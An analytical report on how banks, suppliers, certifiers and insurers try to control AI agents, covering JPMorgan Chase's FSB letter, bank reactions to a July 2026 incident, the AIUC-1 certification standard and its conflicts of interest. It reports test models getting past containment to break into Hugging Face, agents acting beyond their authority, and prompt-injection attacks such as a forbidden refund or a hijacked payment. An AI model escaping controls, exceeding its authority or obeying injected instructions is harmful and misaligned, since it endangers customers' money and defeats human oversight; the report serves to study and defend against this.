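For five of the eight practices, the advice is only that firms "should consider" the control, so a bank that considered containment and rejected it would still have followed the advice. The same wording applies to testing whether someone can induce an agent to exceed its authority.

Most of the practices depend on delegated authority, meaning that an agent acts within powers that a person or department has given it. JPMorgan Chase notes that an agent may act in its own right, on behalf of an individual, or as a privileged part of a system, and that each arrangement has different implications for authorisation and accountability. For example, an agent that represents a junior analyst should presumably see only the files the analyst may see. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight represents no particular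 person, so its owner has to set its limits directly.

The bank also wants firms to keep records that let an investigator reconstruct who authorised an important action, within what scope, and how that authority changed. Suppose a client adviser asks an agent to arrange a transfer of up to $10,000, and the agent passes the job to a payment agent. An ordinary log might show only that the payment agent sent the money. The records that JPMorgan Chase describes would trace the transfer back to the adviser's request. They would also show whether "up to $10,000" had become "the full balance" when the first agent passed on the job.

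Escalation boundaries determine when an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or leave a decision to a person. The bank suggests basing them on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effects outside the firm. An agent that handles complaints might draft replies on its own, need one approval for a refund and two for closing an account, and be unable to delete a recorded call. Because human review has practical limits when several agents work together, the bank also recommends automatic checks.

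JPMorgan Chase advises firms testing an agent to examine the steps it takes as well as its final result. An agent might answer a question about one customer correctly after reading the records of 10,000 others. A tester who checked only the answer would pass the agent, but the bank regards access beyond what the task needs as a possible sign of misuse or of an agent expanding beyond its role.

The bank calls many of these practices "nascent", says that firms do not yet apply them uniformly, and describes its own framework as one it is building to support more advanced agents in the future. It does not say how many agents it has tested, changed or refused. Meanwhile, all the major US banks already use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to a Reuters report that Hindustan Times carried in November.

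JPMorgan Chase also opposes a uniform set of controls. It contrasts an agent that can only read internal research reports and route them to analysts with one that reads unvetted messages from customers, handles their personal data and can communicate externally. The customer-facing agent needs stricter limits because an attacker can send it instructions and use it to extract data. But under a proportionate approach, the firm that wants to use an agent also assesses the agent's risk, and can skip many of the controls if it rates that risk as low.

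### What JPMorgan Chase can demand from suppliers

JPMorgan Chase wants firmer rules for suppliers than for banks. It asks for minimum controls on suppliers, but would like the FSB to give banks illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements. The bank adds in a footnote that the FSB's 2023 toolkit on third-party risk already includes direct requirements for critical service providers.

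This request is odd from such a large buyer, because JPMorgan Chase already imposes minimum controls on its suppliers. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists the changes made to them that December. Suppliers "must regularly conduct" exercises such as red-teaming, whereas the earlier text said that a process for attack simulations "should be" in place. They must run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into their systems) at defined intervals and within a standard framework, and be able to trace every account to an individual user.

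None of the listed changes is specific to AI, and the rule on accounts is hard to apply to agents. A supplier could comply by giving each agent its own account and naming a responsible employee. It could also let the agent use that employee's login, but the logs would then not distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. An earlier edition, JPMorgan Chase's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022), requires suppliers to apply the controls to new and emerging technologies, so the bank could argue that they already cover agents, though suppliers would still have to guess how to apply them.

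At least one supplier, Synthetic Users, has changed its documents to suit JPMorgan Chase. In the change history of its *Third-Party Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company attributes the March revision to a JPMorgan Chase control assessment. The company added risk tiers with "JPMC-required factors", a register of 19 subcontractors, and a table of how often to monitor them. This is good evidence that a large customer can change a supplier's paperwork, but weaker evidence about security, since a company can list subcontractors without examining any of them.

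The bank seems to have less power over the largest technology companies. Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, complained in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) that software delivered as an online service leaves organisations with "little choice" but to rely on a small set of leading providers. He published the letter in April 2025, more than a year before the bank wrote to the FSB. His complaint suggests that the bank wants a rule for all suppliers partly because its own leverage is weak, and not just because a common minimum is convenient. Such a rule would also help smaller banks, which have even less bargaining power.

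Opet wrote that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to isolate some compromised providers. He was particularly worried about services that connect directly to a firm's internal systems. In his example, an AI service that optimises calendars gets read-only access to corporate email through an authentication token, a digital pass that stands in for a password. An attacker who compromises the service can then read confidential messages. He named AI agents among the products that spread this risk. He asked suppliers for continuous evidence that their controls work, and urged other customers to reject such direct connections until better solutions exist.

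The letter set no contract terms, deadline or penalty. Some readers attributed requirements to it that Opet had not written. For example, Buckley (2025), in *Infrastructure for Trust*, an article for the trade association techUK, reported that the bank now required suppliers to document training data, model development and fairness assessments.

The letter's documented effects are modest. Shashoua (2025) reports in *Third-Party Risk Alarm* that it caused a buzz at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event, and well beyond it. Zafin (2025), which sells software to banks, responded within days that it had built its platform to meet these demands from the start. Whether that is true or just marketing, the letter may have changed nothing at Zafin. The bank tightened its supplier controls eight months later, but gave no reasons connecting the change to the letter. The revised controls still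 rely on an annual risk assessment, although Opet had criticised suppliers for relying on annual checks.

Some of JPMorgan Chase's conditions for AI suppliers come from legislation. In a letter of 24 February 2026, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, the bank tells suppliers that their systems must meet the legal requirements on which its own compliance depends.

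### The banks' own agents after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI said it had tested them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. On 23 November Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had responded by tightening the limits on their own agents. The version in Hindustan Times gives the number of sources for most of the measures:

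| Reported measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, and reviewing "kill switches" | Four |
| Testing, reinforcing or extending access controls that already existed | Three |
| Restricting agents' credentials and activities, and isolating test environments from daily operations | Two |
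| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for when an agent has to shut down | One |

Reuters names none of these sources. It describes them as banking and industry sources, so some may work for technology companies or consultancies rather than banks. It doesn't say how many sources there were in total, and the four people who described one measure may or may not be the four who described another. It also doesn't name any bank that took a particular measure. The Reuters report is reasonable evidence that some banks are restricting their agents' access, but much weaker evidence that limits on running time are common.

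The measures address what went wrong in July. OpenAI's models escaped from a test, so isolating test environments is an obvious response. Keeping passwords out of an agent's reach makes it harder for the agent to gain new access by using an employee's identity, and keeping activity records out of its reach stops it from altering the evidence. Limiting running time gives an agent that has gone wrong fewer chances to find a way around a control. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

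A bank may hesitate to use the kill switch on an agent it depends on if no backup process can take over. If an agent screens payments for fraud, for example, stopping it without a backup means either delaying payments or letting them through unchecked. According to one source, banks are testing backups for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews.

Reuters' sources attribute the tightening to the July incidents, but some of it was already under way. The German-language version of the story, cash.ch's *Insider*, reports that many banks had restricted their agents before the Hugging Face break-in and have tightened the limits since. JPMorgan Chase's letter to the FSB, from the same month as the break-in, recommends limiting agents' access, recording who authorised what, having a way to halt an agent, and keeping fallback processes. The bank had probably been working on these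 ideas for more than a few weeks. The incident may have persuaded managers to pay for controls that their security staff already wanted, which would still be an important effect.

Incident counts cannot yet show whether the controls have prevented any harm. The sources told Reuters that no bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind, so there was no count to reduce. A few more months without an incident would also be weak evidence. If, for illustration, 20 large banks each had a 5% chance of such an incident per year under the old controls, they would average one a year between them, or a third of one in the four months from July to November. The chance of none in those four months would be e^(−1/3), or about 72%, even if the new controls had no effect.

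Banks could learn more from near misses by counting how often an agent attempts something outside its authority and how often a control stops it. They could also run the same hostile tests before and after tightening an agent's limits. Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former official at a US bank regulator, told Reuters that banks now put much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment. That monitoring would produce these counts, but Reuters reports none.

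One source said that the Hugging Face incident discouraged banks from adopting the latest AI models. That may reduce the risk from agents more than any of the technical limits. But banks also lose out if the newer models would have been better at finding fraud or fixing weak software, and nobody has measured either the reduction in risk or the lost benefit.

### Customers' agents at the login page

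In October the banks had to deal with agents they had neither built nor bought. Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, several weeks earlier, and banks worried that customers would give such assistants their passwords and ask them to manage household cash. The law firm Hunton summarises what four institutions did between 13 and 20 October.

| Institution | Outside agents that log in as the customer | What remains possible |
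|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not permitted. From January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access anyway authorises everything it does | Reading data such as balances through approved data-sharing services; no payments |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked if unauthorised | Controlled connections, still in development, for reading information without moving money |
| Citigroup | Not permitted | Limited read-only access through certain data-sharing services |
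| Wells Fargo | Permitted "at your own risk" under terms effective 24 November | Agent use, which the bank may limit or end at any time |

Hunton writes that four banks chose a hard block, but its own details show only three, because Wells Fargo changed who bears the loss without blocking agents. JPMorgan Chase doesn't allow outside agents to log in, and it also changed who bears the loss if one does. Under its new agreement, it will treat instructions from an agent that logs in with a customer's password as the customer's own.

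The security argument for blocking is strong. An agent that uses a customer's password, like one that uses a clerk's login, inherits all of that person's permissions and leaves no separate record. The customer also has to help it past multi-factor authentication, which defeats the purpose of that check. Criminals run phishing campaigns with fake agents, according to Hunton, and a bank can't easily tell fake agents from genuine ones. Genuine agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

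There is less evidence of actual harm. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money, but he didn't say how many of these the clients had wanted. Business Today cites an Axios report, based on people familiar with the matter, that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. Neither account includes a confirmed loss.

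Read-only access removes the most direct danger, that an agent will be tricked into making a payment, but it doesn't protect the data. Opet's example of the calendar service applies here too, because a thief who takes over a budgeting agent could read account balances and transactions, and perhaps use them to write a convincing scam message.

Shifting liability protects the customer much less than a block does. If a hidden instruction makes an agent send $5,000 to a thief, Wells Fargo's terms treat the payment as authorised, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do. The terms may persuade some customers not to share their passwords with an agent. Those who still do take on a risk that most can't assess, because few could test an agent or read its logs. The agent's developer isn't a party to the agreement between bank and customer, so the clause puts no direct pressure on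 the company best placed to fix the agent. It is also uncertain how far such clauses can be enforced, because regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to Hunton.

In Hunton's account, none of the four institutions offered to admit an agent based on an authority map or test results. They set rules for outside agents as a group, which takes less work than examining each one and is probably safer for now. But this gives developers little reward for making a safer agent, because the same block applies however careful they are.

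### Security and the banks' interest in deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to keep these agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, into alternatives that yield 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Banks lend out these cheap deposits, and Hunton cites an estimate that such moves could cost them $47 billion a year. If that cost were only the extra interest, it would correspond to roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in deposits.

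Concern about theft and concern about losing deposits could each explain why the banks stopped agents from moving money but still let them read balances. Read access still puts some deposits at risk, because an agent that sees an idle $10,000 can advise the customer to move it by hand. Wells Fargo has the same interest in keeping deposits and did not block agents, so that interest doesn't always lead to a ban, though the bank kept the right to impose one later.

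Banks' actions once a safer channel exists will reveal more about their motives. A bank could let an identified agent transfer money only between accounts in the customer's own name, with a daily cap and a delay before the first transfer to a new account. This would prevent most thefts by a hijacked agent, because the money would stay with the customer. It would also allow the transfers through which banks lose cheap deposits. If a bank refused even this arrangement, the security explanation would look weak. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy through which an agent can identify itself to companies, so banks may face this choice fairly soon. In October, JPMorgan Chase gave no timeline for direct access.

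Amazon, Delta and Yelp, which don't hold deposits, have also acted to shut agents out, according to Hunton, so deposits can't be the whole explanation. These companies may have commercial motives, since a customer who shops through an agent sees fewer of their advertisements and offers. The banks may also want to keep customers away from a competitor, since several are building their own agent tools and Schwab has already launched an assistant called Charley.

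A bank's block on AI agents can prevent theft even if the bank imposed it out of self-interest. The motive matters mainly because it affects how long the block lasts and how much customers lose. A bank that blocks agents to keep its deposits has little reason to lift the block when agents become safer, so its customers would keep giving up interest for a smaller security benefit.

### How much of this was the banks' own choice

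Supervisors were asking banks about agents during the same months. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported on 12 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. By October, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators were asking banks more specifically what limits they place on their systems, what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. This comes from Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story that cites six unnamed sources, two of them for most of these questions.

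The list closely resembles the controls that banks reportedly tightened by November. The sources said regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. But an examiner's questions influence banks even without an order. A bank that can't explain how it would stop an agent will expect to be asked again at the next examination. Its managers may then buy a kill switch without being ordered to, and it is hard to say whether that decision is voluntary.

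As of May, US regulators had set no formal expectations on AI and cyber risk, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. US banks therefore had more freedom to choose their own controls, but examiners wanted to hear about them. The FSB's practices don't bind US banks either, and its final report was due only later in 2026, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*.

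Law also influenced the read-only compromise of October. In 2024 the US consumer finance regulator adopted a rule requiring banks to share account data with services their customers authorise, through dedicated connections that don't need the customer's password. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and the regulator is now rewriting it. Hunton sees the banks' position as applying the same design to agents. The revised rule may settle whether an agent's developer can count as the customer's authorised representative and whether banks can charge for access. That would leave less for banks to decide in their own agreements.

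European banks have less choice in what they require of suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes financial firms include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as rights of access and audit where a service supports a critical function. A bank that demands to inspect a supplier's controls may therefore be obeying the law. DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of the most critical suppliers, and they plan to pay increasing attention to the risks of advanced AI models in that oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). JPMorgan Chase requested something similar from the FSB.

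On 7 July the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly and asked each for a plan against AI-enabled cyberattacks by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster repair of software flaws, better detection, closer monitoring of suppliers, and improved backups, according to OKdiario's *El BCE aumenta la presión sobre los bancos*. The order also applies to the European units of JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), so two of the four institutions that restricted customers' agents in October had a plan due to the ECB that same month. The plans mainly concern attackers who use AI, and a bank could write a good one without limiting its own agents. But one of Reuters' sources said that euro-zone banks also had to map where they use AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

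Even with this much supervision, the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The share is that high partly because supervisors look thoroughly, and it covers all of a bank's technology, most of which has nothing to do with agents.

Suppose a bank shortened its agents' running time in September. Its managers had read about Hugging Face, an examiner had asked in June how they control AI, and its European unit was preparing a plan for the ECB. Any of these might have prompted the change, and even the bank's own staff might disagree about which was decisive. The best available comparison is with companies that have no bank supervisor. The VentureBeat survey that Plumb reported, which was not limited to banks, found fewer organisations willing to rely on automated checks alone in August than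 in July. If that drop was real, at least some firms grew more cautious without pressure from a bank examiner.

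## Certification: the AIUC-1 standard for agents

JPMorgan Chase can send suppliers its own list of controls, but a smaller bank may lack both the staff to examine an agent and the purchasing power to make its supplier cooperate. With certification, one outside auditor checks the product against a published standard, and every customer can use the result. AIUC-1 is a certification standard written specifically for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025 along with audits and liability insurance.

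### Who wrote AIUC-1 and what it requires

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani worked on insurance at McKinsey and then helped run METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They wrote the standard with help from a partner at the law firm Orrick and researchers from MIT, Stanford and the research organisation MITRE.

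Companies that sell agents also contributed. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents, helps shape the requirements for voice. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, calls itself a founding technical contributor. Such companies know how agents fail in practice, but both have since obtained certificates under rules they helped write.

AIUC sent the text of its July 2026 release to the FSB with AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026). It contains 51 requirements in six groups:

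| Group | Requirements | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customer data, leaks, access to data |
| B. Security | 10 | Prompt injection, unauthorised actions, user access |
| C. Safety | 12 | Harmful or out-of-scope output, testing before launch |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Invented answers, unsafe use of tools |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, approval of changes, logs |
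| F. Society | 2 | Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

These requirements contain 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide that ElevenLabs published. Some controls depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces tests that a coding agent does not.

A few requirements address an agent's authority directly. A003 requires suppliers to limit data access "based on task, user role, agent role and context". B006 covers agents "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges", and D003 covers tool calls that exceed the same limits. D004 requires outside experts to test those tool calls at least quarterly, and B001 requires adversarial testing, including prompt injection, at least quarterly.

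Under each requirement, AIUC-1 lists what a supplier "should" do and what it "may" do. The difference matters for the hypothetical payment agent, which let an outsider change a payee's bank details and collect the payments.

| Safeguard for the payment agent | Where AIUC-1 mentions it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to data the task needs | A003 | Should |
| No connection to unapproved systems | B006 | Should |
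| Limits on payments | D003, "rate limits and transaction caps" | Should |
| An identity of its own | A003 | May |
| Human approval of sensitive actions | D003 | May |
| Separation of editing bank details from paying | A003, "segregation of duties" | May |
| A way for users to pause or stop it | C009 | The whole requirement is optional |

The supplier of that agent could therefore meet every "should" in the table and leave the theft possible. The thief uses two permitted actions, so a tester who looks only for unauthorised tool calls would miss the theft. The quarterly tests might expose it if the tester also checks what permitted actions can do in combination.

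The two requirements in group F are looser still. They require the supplier to "implement or document guardrails", so a written description may be enough.

### From scope to certificate

The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). Schellman is an auditing firm and was the first that AIUC accredited. Its description and Limebear's agree on most of the steps:

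1. The supplier and AIUC decide which agent to assess, and AIUC gathers policies, technical documents and existing test procedures to find gaps.
2. The supplier closes the gaps with AIUC's help.
3. AIUC attacks the live system, for example with prompt injections and attempts to extract data or misuse tools.
4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the agent conforms to the standard.
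5. The supplier receives a full report and, if it passes, a certificate valid for 12 months.
6. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the controls again after a year.

The certificate's value to a buyer depends on its scope. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier chooses what counts as one and which one to certify. A supplier could certify an agent that only answers questions and sell a version that also issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

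Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job-seekers and strongly favours AIUC, describes how the testing might go for a customer-support agent. A tester uses prompt injection to get a full refund that company policy forbids. The supplier then adds a policy check and requires a person to approve large refunds. AIUC repeats the failed test until the agent passes.

This helps improve an agent, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the agent fails, because after enough rounds every supplier that stays in the process passes the tests it has seen. A buyer would learn more from the first-round results and the results on fresh attacks, and should ask whether the report lists them separately.

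Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC told the FSB that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's materials. AIUC is the better source on its own procedure, and by its account it makes the final decision as well as doing the testing.

The quarterly tests are an advantage over an annual audit because a model can change several times in a year. But according to Zeltser, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest retest. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) adds that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for a supplier that fails a retest. Mindgard sells continuous testing and benefits when suppliers worry about this, but it is still sensible to cover it in the purchase contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to report a failed retest within a week.

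Between tests, requirement E004 applies: the supplier must name a person who approves important changes, such as a new model. For less obvious changes, the standard gives a 10% shift in evaluation results as an example threshold. This is too coarse for security. If an agent's resistance to attacks drops from 99% to 90%, the score changes by about 9%, which is below the threshold, but ten times as many attacks succeed.

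### What ElevenLabs and UiPath published

On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had become the first company with an insurance policy for AI voice agents based on AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. According to ElevenLabs, the agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and the certification made the insurance available.

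ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness, but its announcement gives no pass rate or list of failures. It also doesn't explain how testers chose the agents or divided the tests among the categories. An even division would give about 417 tests per category. If the agents had passed all 417, the 3/*n* bound would put the failure rate in that category below about 0.7%, provided the tests were independent.

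The missing figures probably exist. Limebear lists pass and fail rates for each risk category among the standard's benefits to risk teams, and the supplier receives a full breakdown. ElevenLabs may have a good reason to withhold the details, since a list of successful attacks would help criminals, but it could publish the rates without describing the attacks.

The announcement mentions wrong information given to a customer as an example of an insurable risk, but does not give the insurance policy's insurer, limit, price or exclusions. When AIUC launched, it advertised cover for losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs may have bought much less than that maximum.

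ElevenLabs also says that a customer who builds an agent on its platform starts up to 75% of the way to certification. According to Limebear, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it finished the rest in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. The process may have been quick because the platform's built-in controls already met most of the requirements, or because the remaining examination was light. Immobiliare.it's agent still needed its own certificate because the company had chosen the agent's instructions, data and tools.

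UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* describes more than 2,000 technical evaluations of three products: a document-extraction service called IXP, its Agents product and its assistant Autopilot. Schellman audited the policies and safeguards, and evaluators then return every quarter. UiPath lists invented answers, misuse of tools, data leaks and prompt injection among the risks the certification covers, but publishes no results for any of them.

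UiPath also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register. *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) gives the date, 26 February 2026, and the version of the standard, AIUC-1 v1.0, but does not name the certified products or report any test results. A buyer can therefore do little more with the entry than check that a certificate exists.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests and UiPath's through 2,000, but a buyer can't infer from these totals that ElevenLabs' agents are safer. Many of the tests may be near-copies of one another, and the two companies' agents do different jobs. A buyer can conclude only that the agents were tested extensively.

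### What a bank would still have to test

AIUC proposed that the FSB's guidance say that a supplier's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use. This is plainly right, and it lowers the value of what AIUC sells. AIUC also wants banks to check each use in proportion to its risk, and to bring in outside assessors where they lack the skill or independence to do so. The outside assessments would create business for AIUC, which disclosed its commercial interest.

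Suppose a bank buys a certified agent to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. The certificate may show that the agent resisted thousands of attacks in the configuration AIUC examined. The bank then connects the agent to a payments system and a supplier database that AIUC has never seen. In that setting, the bank's testers would still have to try the doctored invoice and the two-step theft, and check that the payment limit, the approvals and the means of stopping the agent work.

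A good certification report could shorten this work. If AIUC has already tried hundreds of kinds of prompt injection against the same model, the bank can concentrate on attacks that exploit its own database. If the report covers an older model or leaves out a tool that the bank will use, the bank has to do more of the testing itself.

AIUC suggested that banks reassess an agent after certain changes, including a new model, new instructions, new tools, higher transaction limits and changes to memory or monitoring. It prefers retesting only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest has not changed. That keeps the cost down, but it is risky for agents because a new tool combined with an old, previously harmless permission can make theft possible.

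### Who pays and who bears the losses

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. The company that wants the certificate pays. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step.

The usual comparison is with credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. An agency that gave a harsh rating risked losing the customer to a more generous rival. AIUC has fewer direct rivals, but its certificate is voluntary, so a supplier that expects to fail can choose not to seek it. AIUC also needs many suppliers to adopt AIUC-1 before buyers will start to ask for it, so driving suppliers away by being strict would hurt it in the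 early years.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business. Kvist told VentureBeat in July 2025 that insurers have an incentive to tell the truth. An insurer that exaggerates a risk loses customers to cheaper competitors, and one that understates it has to pay the claims and may go bankrupt.

That argument is strong for whoever pays the claims, but in the same interview Kvist said that "the balance sheets of the big insurers" would back the policies. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of a later interview with him, traditional insurers hold the risk. Why You Should Join reports that a partner insurer issues the policy and collects the premium, while AIUC earns a commission and may earn more if claims stay low and sales reach a target. If this is correct, AIUC loses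 some income when a certified agent causes a loss, but another company pays for the loss.

In an invented example, an insurer charges $1 million a year to cover an agent for up to $10 million. It pays AIUC 20% of the premium, and another 5% if there is no claim. If the agent causes a $10 million loss, the insurer pays $10 million, while AIUC loses a $50,000 bonus but keeps $200,000. Ignoring its other costs, the insurer should refuse the agent if the chance of such a loss exceeds about 7.5%, but AIUC would make money on this policy alone by certifying the agent even if the loss were certain.

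AIUC also has to consider whether the insurer would leave after a large claim. If losing the partnership would cost AIUC $5 million, it should refuse any agent with more than about a 5% chance of causing such a claim, which makes it stricter than the insurer. The founders' reply therefore depends on whether insurers would notice poor certification and leave. Insurers have a strong reason to watch because they pay the claims, but a new line of business produces few claims to judge by, so a weak standard could look sound for years.

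The reply also applies only to agents insured through AIUC. UiPath's announcement does not mention an insurance policy. If UiPath has none through AIUC, a loss caused by its agents would damage AIUC's reputation but not reduce its commission.

Insurance can still be a useful check. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers because insurers would then put their own capital behind the assessment of risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers excluding AI damages from ordinary corporate policies, so such cover may also become harder to find elsewhere. But the argument for insurance as a check favours giving the insurer control over the tests. A buyer relying on the insurance needs to know who the insurer is, and whether it examined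 the test results itself or just accepted the certificate.

### How independent the auditor is

An outside auditor could compensate for some of AIUC's conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a good case for what independence requires. She was responding to the September 2026 accord in which leading AI companies promised the White House that they would use outside assessors. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

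Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Assessors also need access to enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news. She points out that a favourable report with a narrow scope can mislead customers even if every finding in it is true.

She has a commercial interest, which the article discloses. Her firm, Schellman, sells these assessments, and stricter qualifications for assessors would favour established firms like hers. Her criteria are still useful, partly because they raise a question about the certification that her own firm supports. She writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. Schellman itself says that AIUC helps a supplier fix its gaps and then tests the result.

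Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor, never as an adviser, and that no conflicts of interest cloud its conclusions. The second claim goes too far, because suppliers choose their own auditor from the firms that AIUC approves to audit against AIUC-1. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that Schellman now competes with the British standards body. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, the accountants' reports on suppliers' security that many large buyers require. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

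Desai also appears in UiPath's announcement, saying the company earned its certification "through rigorous evaluation". She may well be right, but Schellman had audited UiPath for two certificates, and a firm that praises a client in the client's marketing will find it harder to publish an embarrassing finding about that client a year later.

Outside oversight may be improving. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, recently announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination of a supplier's general security with AIUC-1 certification. Desai calls this a promising step. The offering brings in a profession with established rules on independence, though the supplier still pays and AIUC still sets the standard for the agent.

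A buyer could avoid some of these problems by paying for the test. Several banks that want the same agent might share the cost of an assessor, choose the attacks themselves and receive the report directly. The supplier would still have to grant access but would have less influence over what the assessor wrote.

### Measuring exposure and incidents

AIUC's response to the FSB contains a proposal that banks could use without buying a certificate. It suggests seven indicators of how much damage an agent could do. For the invented payment agent, they might look like this:

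| Indicator AIUC proposes | The payment agent |
|---|---|
| Number and type of financial actions | One, releasing payments |
| Maximum value and speed of transactions | $5,000 each, $50,000 a day |
| Volume and sensitivity of records | Bank and contact details of 400 suppliers |
| Outside parties it can reach | The 400 suppliers, through payments |
| Systems and providers it depends on | Mailbox, supplier database, payments system, model developer |
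| Number of institutions or business lines sharing its model, platform or data | Probably unknown to the company |
| Time to detect, contain and reverse an error | Three days, on the earlier assumption |

AIUC does not want to combine these into a single score, but multiplying the daily limit by the detection time gives the possible loss, again $150,000. The company can halve that loss by halving either the daily limit or the detection time, and it can compare the cost of each.

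The indicator for shared models and platforms matters most to insurers and supervisors. If 100 companies run the same payment agent and one flaw affects them all, the loss could reach $15 million within three days. An insurer that treated the 100 policies as independent would badly underestimate the chance of a loss that large. AIUC sees the same risk in its own industry and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss an attack, every agent it certifies may be vulnerable to it.

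AIUC also asked for a common way to classify incidents and near misses. Each record would include the source of the failure, its consequences, the time to detection and the control that prevented or limited the loss. Researchers could use these records to start finding out whether certified agents cause less harm. In their announcements, ElevenLabs and UiPath reported how many tests their agents underwent but gave no incident rates from before or after certification. AIUC told the FSB that the FSB's report should include a case in which a firm restricted, delayed or rejected an agent because the evidence was insufficient, but AIUC did not submit one itself.

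Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified suppliers could easily mislead. Careful suppliers are more likely to seek a certificate, so they might have fewer incidents even if the certificate had no effect. They may also keep better logs and so report more incidents, which would make certification look harmful.

The comparison would need many agents as well. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few suppliers have that many. ElevenLabs, with three million agents on one platform, could perhaps compare customers' agents before and after certification, and also compare them with similar agents whose owners applied later. That would remove some of the differences between careful and careless suppliers, because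 all the agents would have the same underlying controls.

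## Insurance: exclusions, conditions of cover and the record of cyber insurance

An insurer pays when an agent it covers causes a loss, so it has its own reason to examine the agent's controls, regardless of who certified them, and to press the insured firm to improve them.

### How an insurer can change what a firm does

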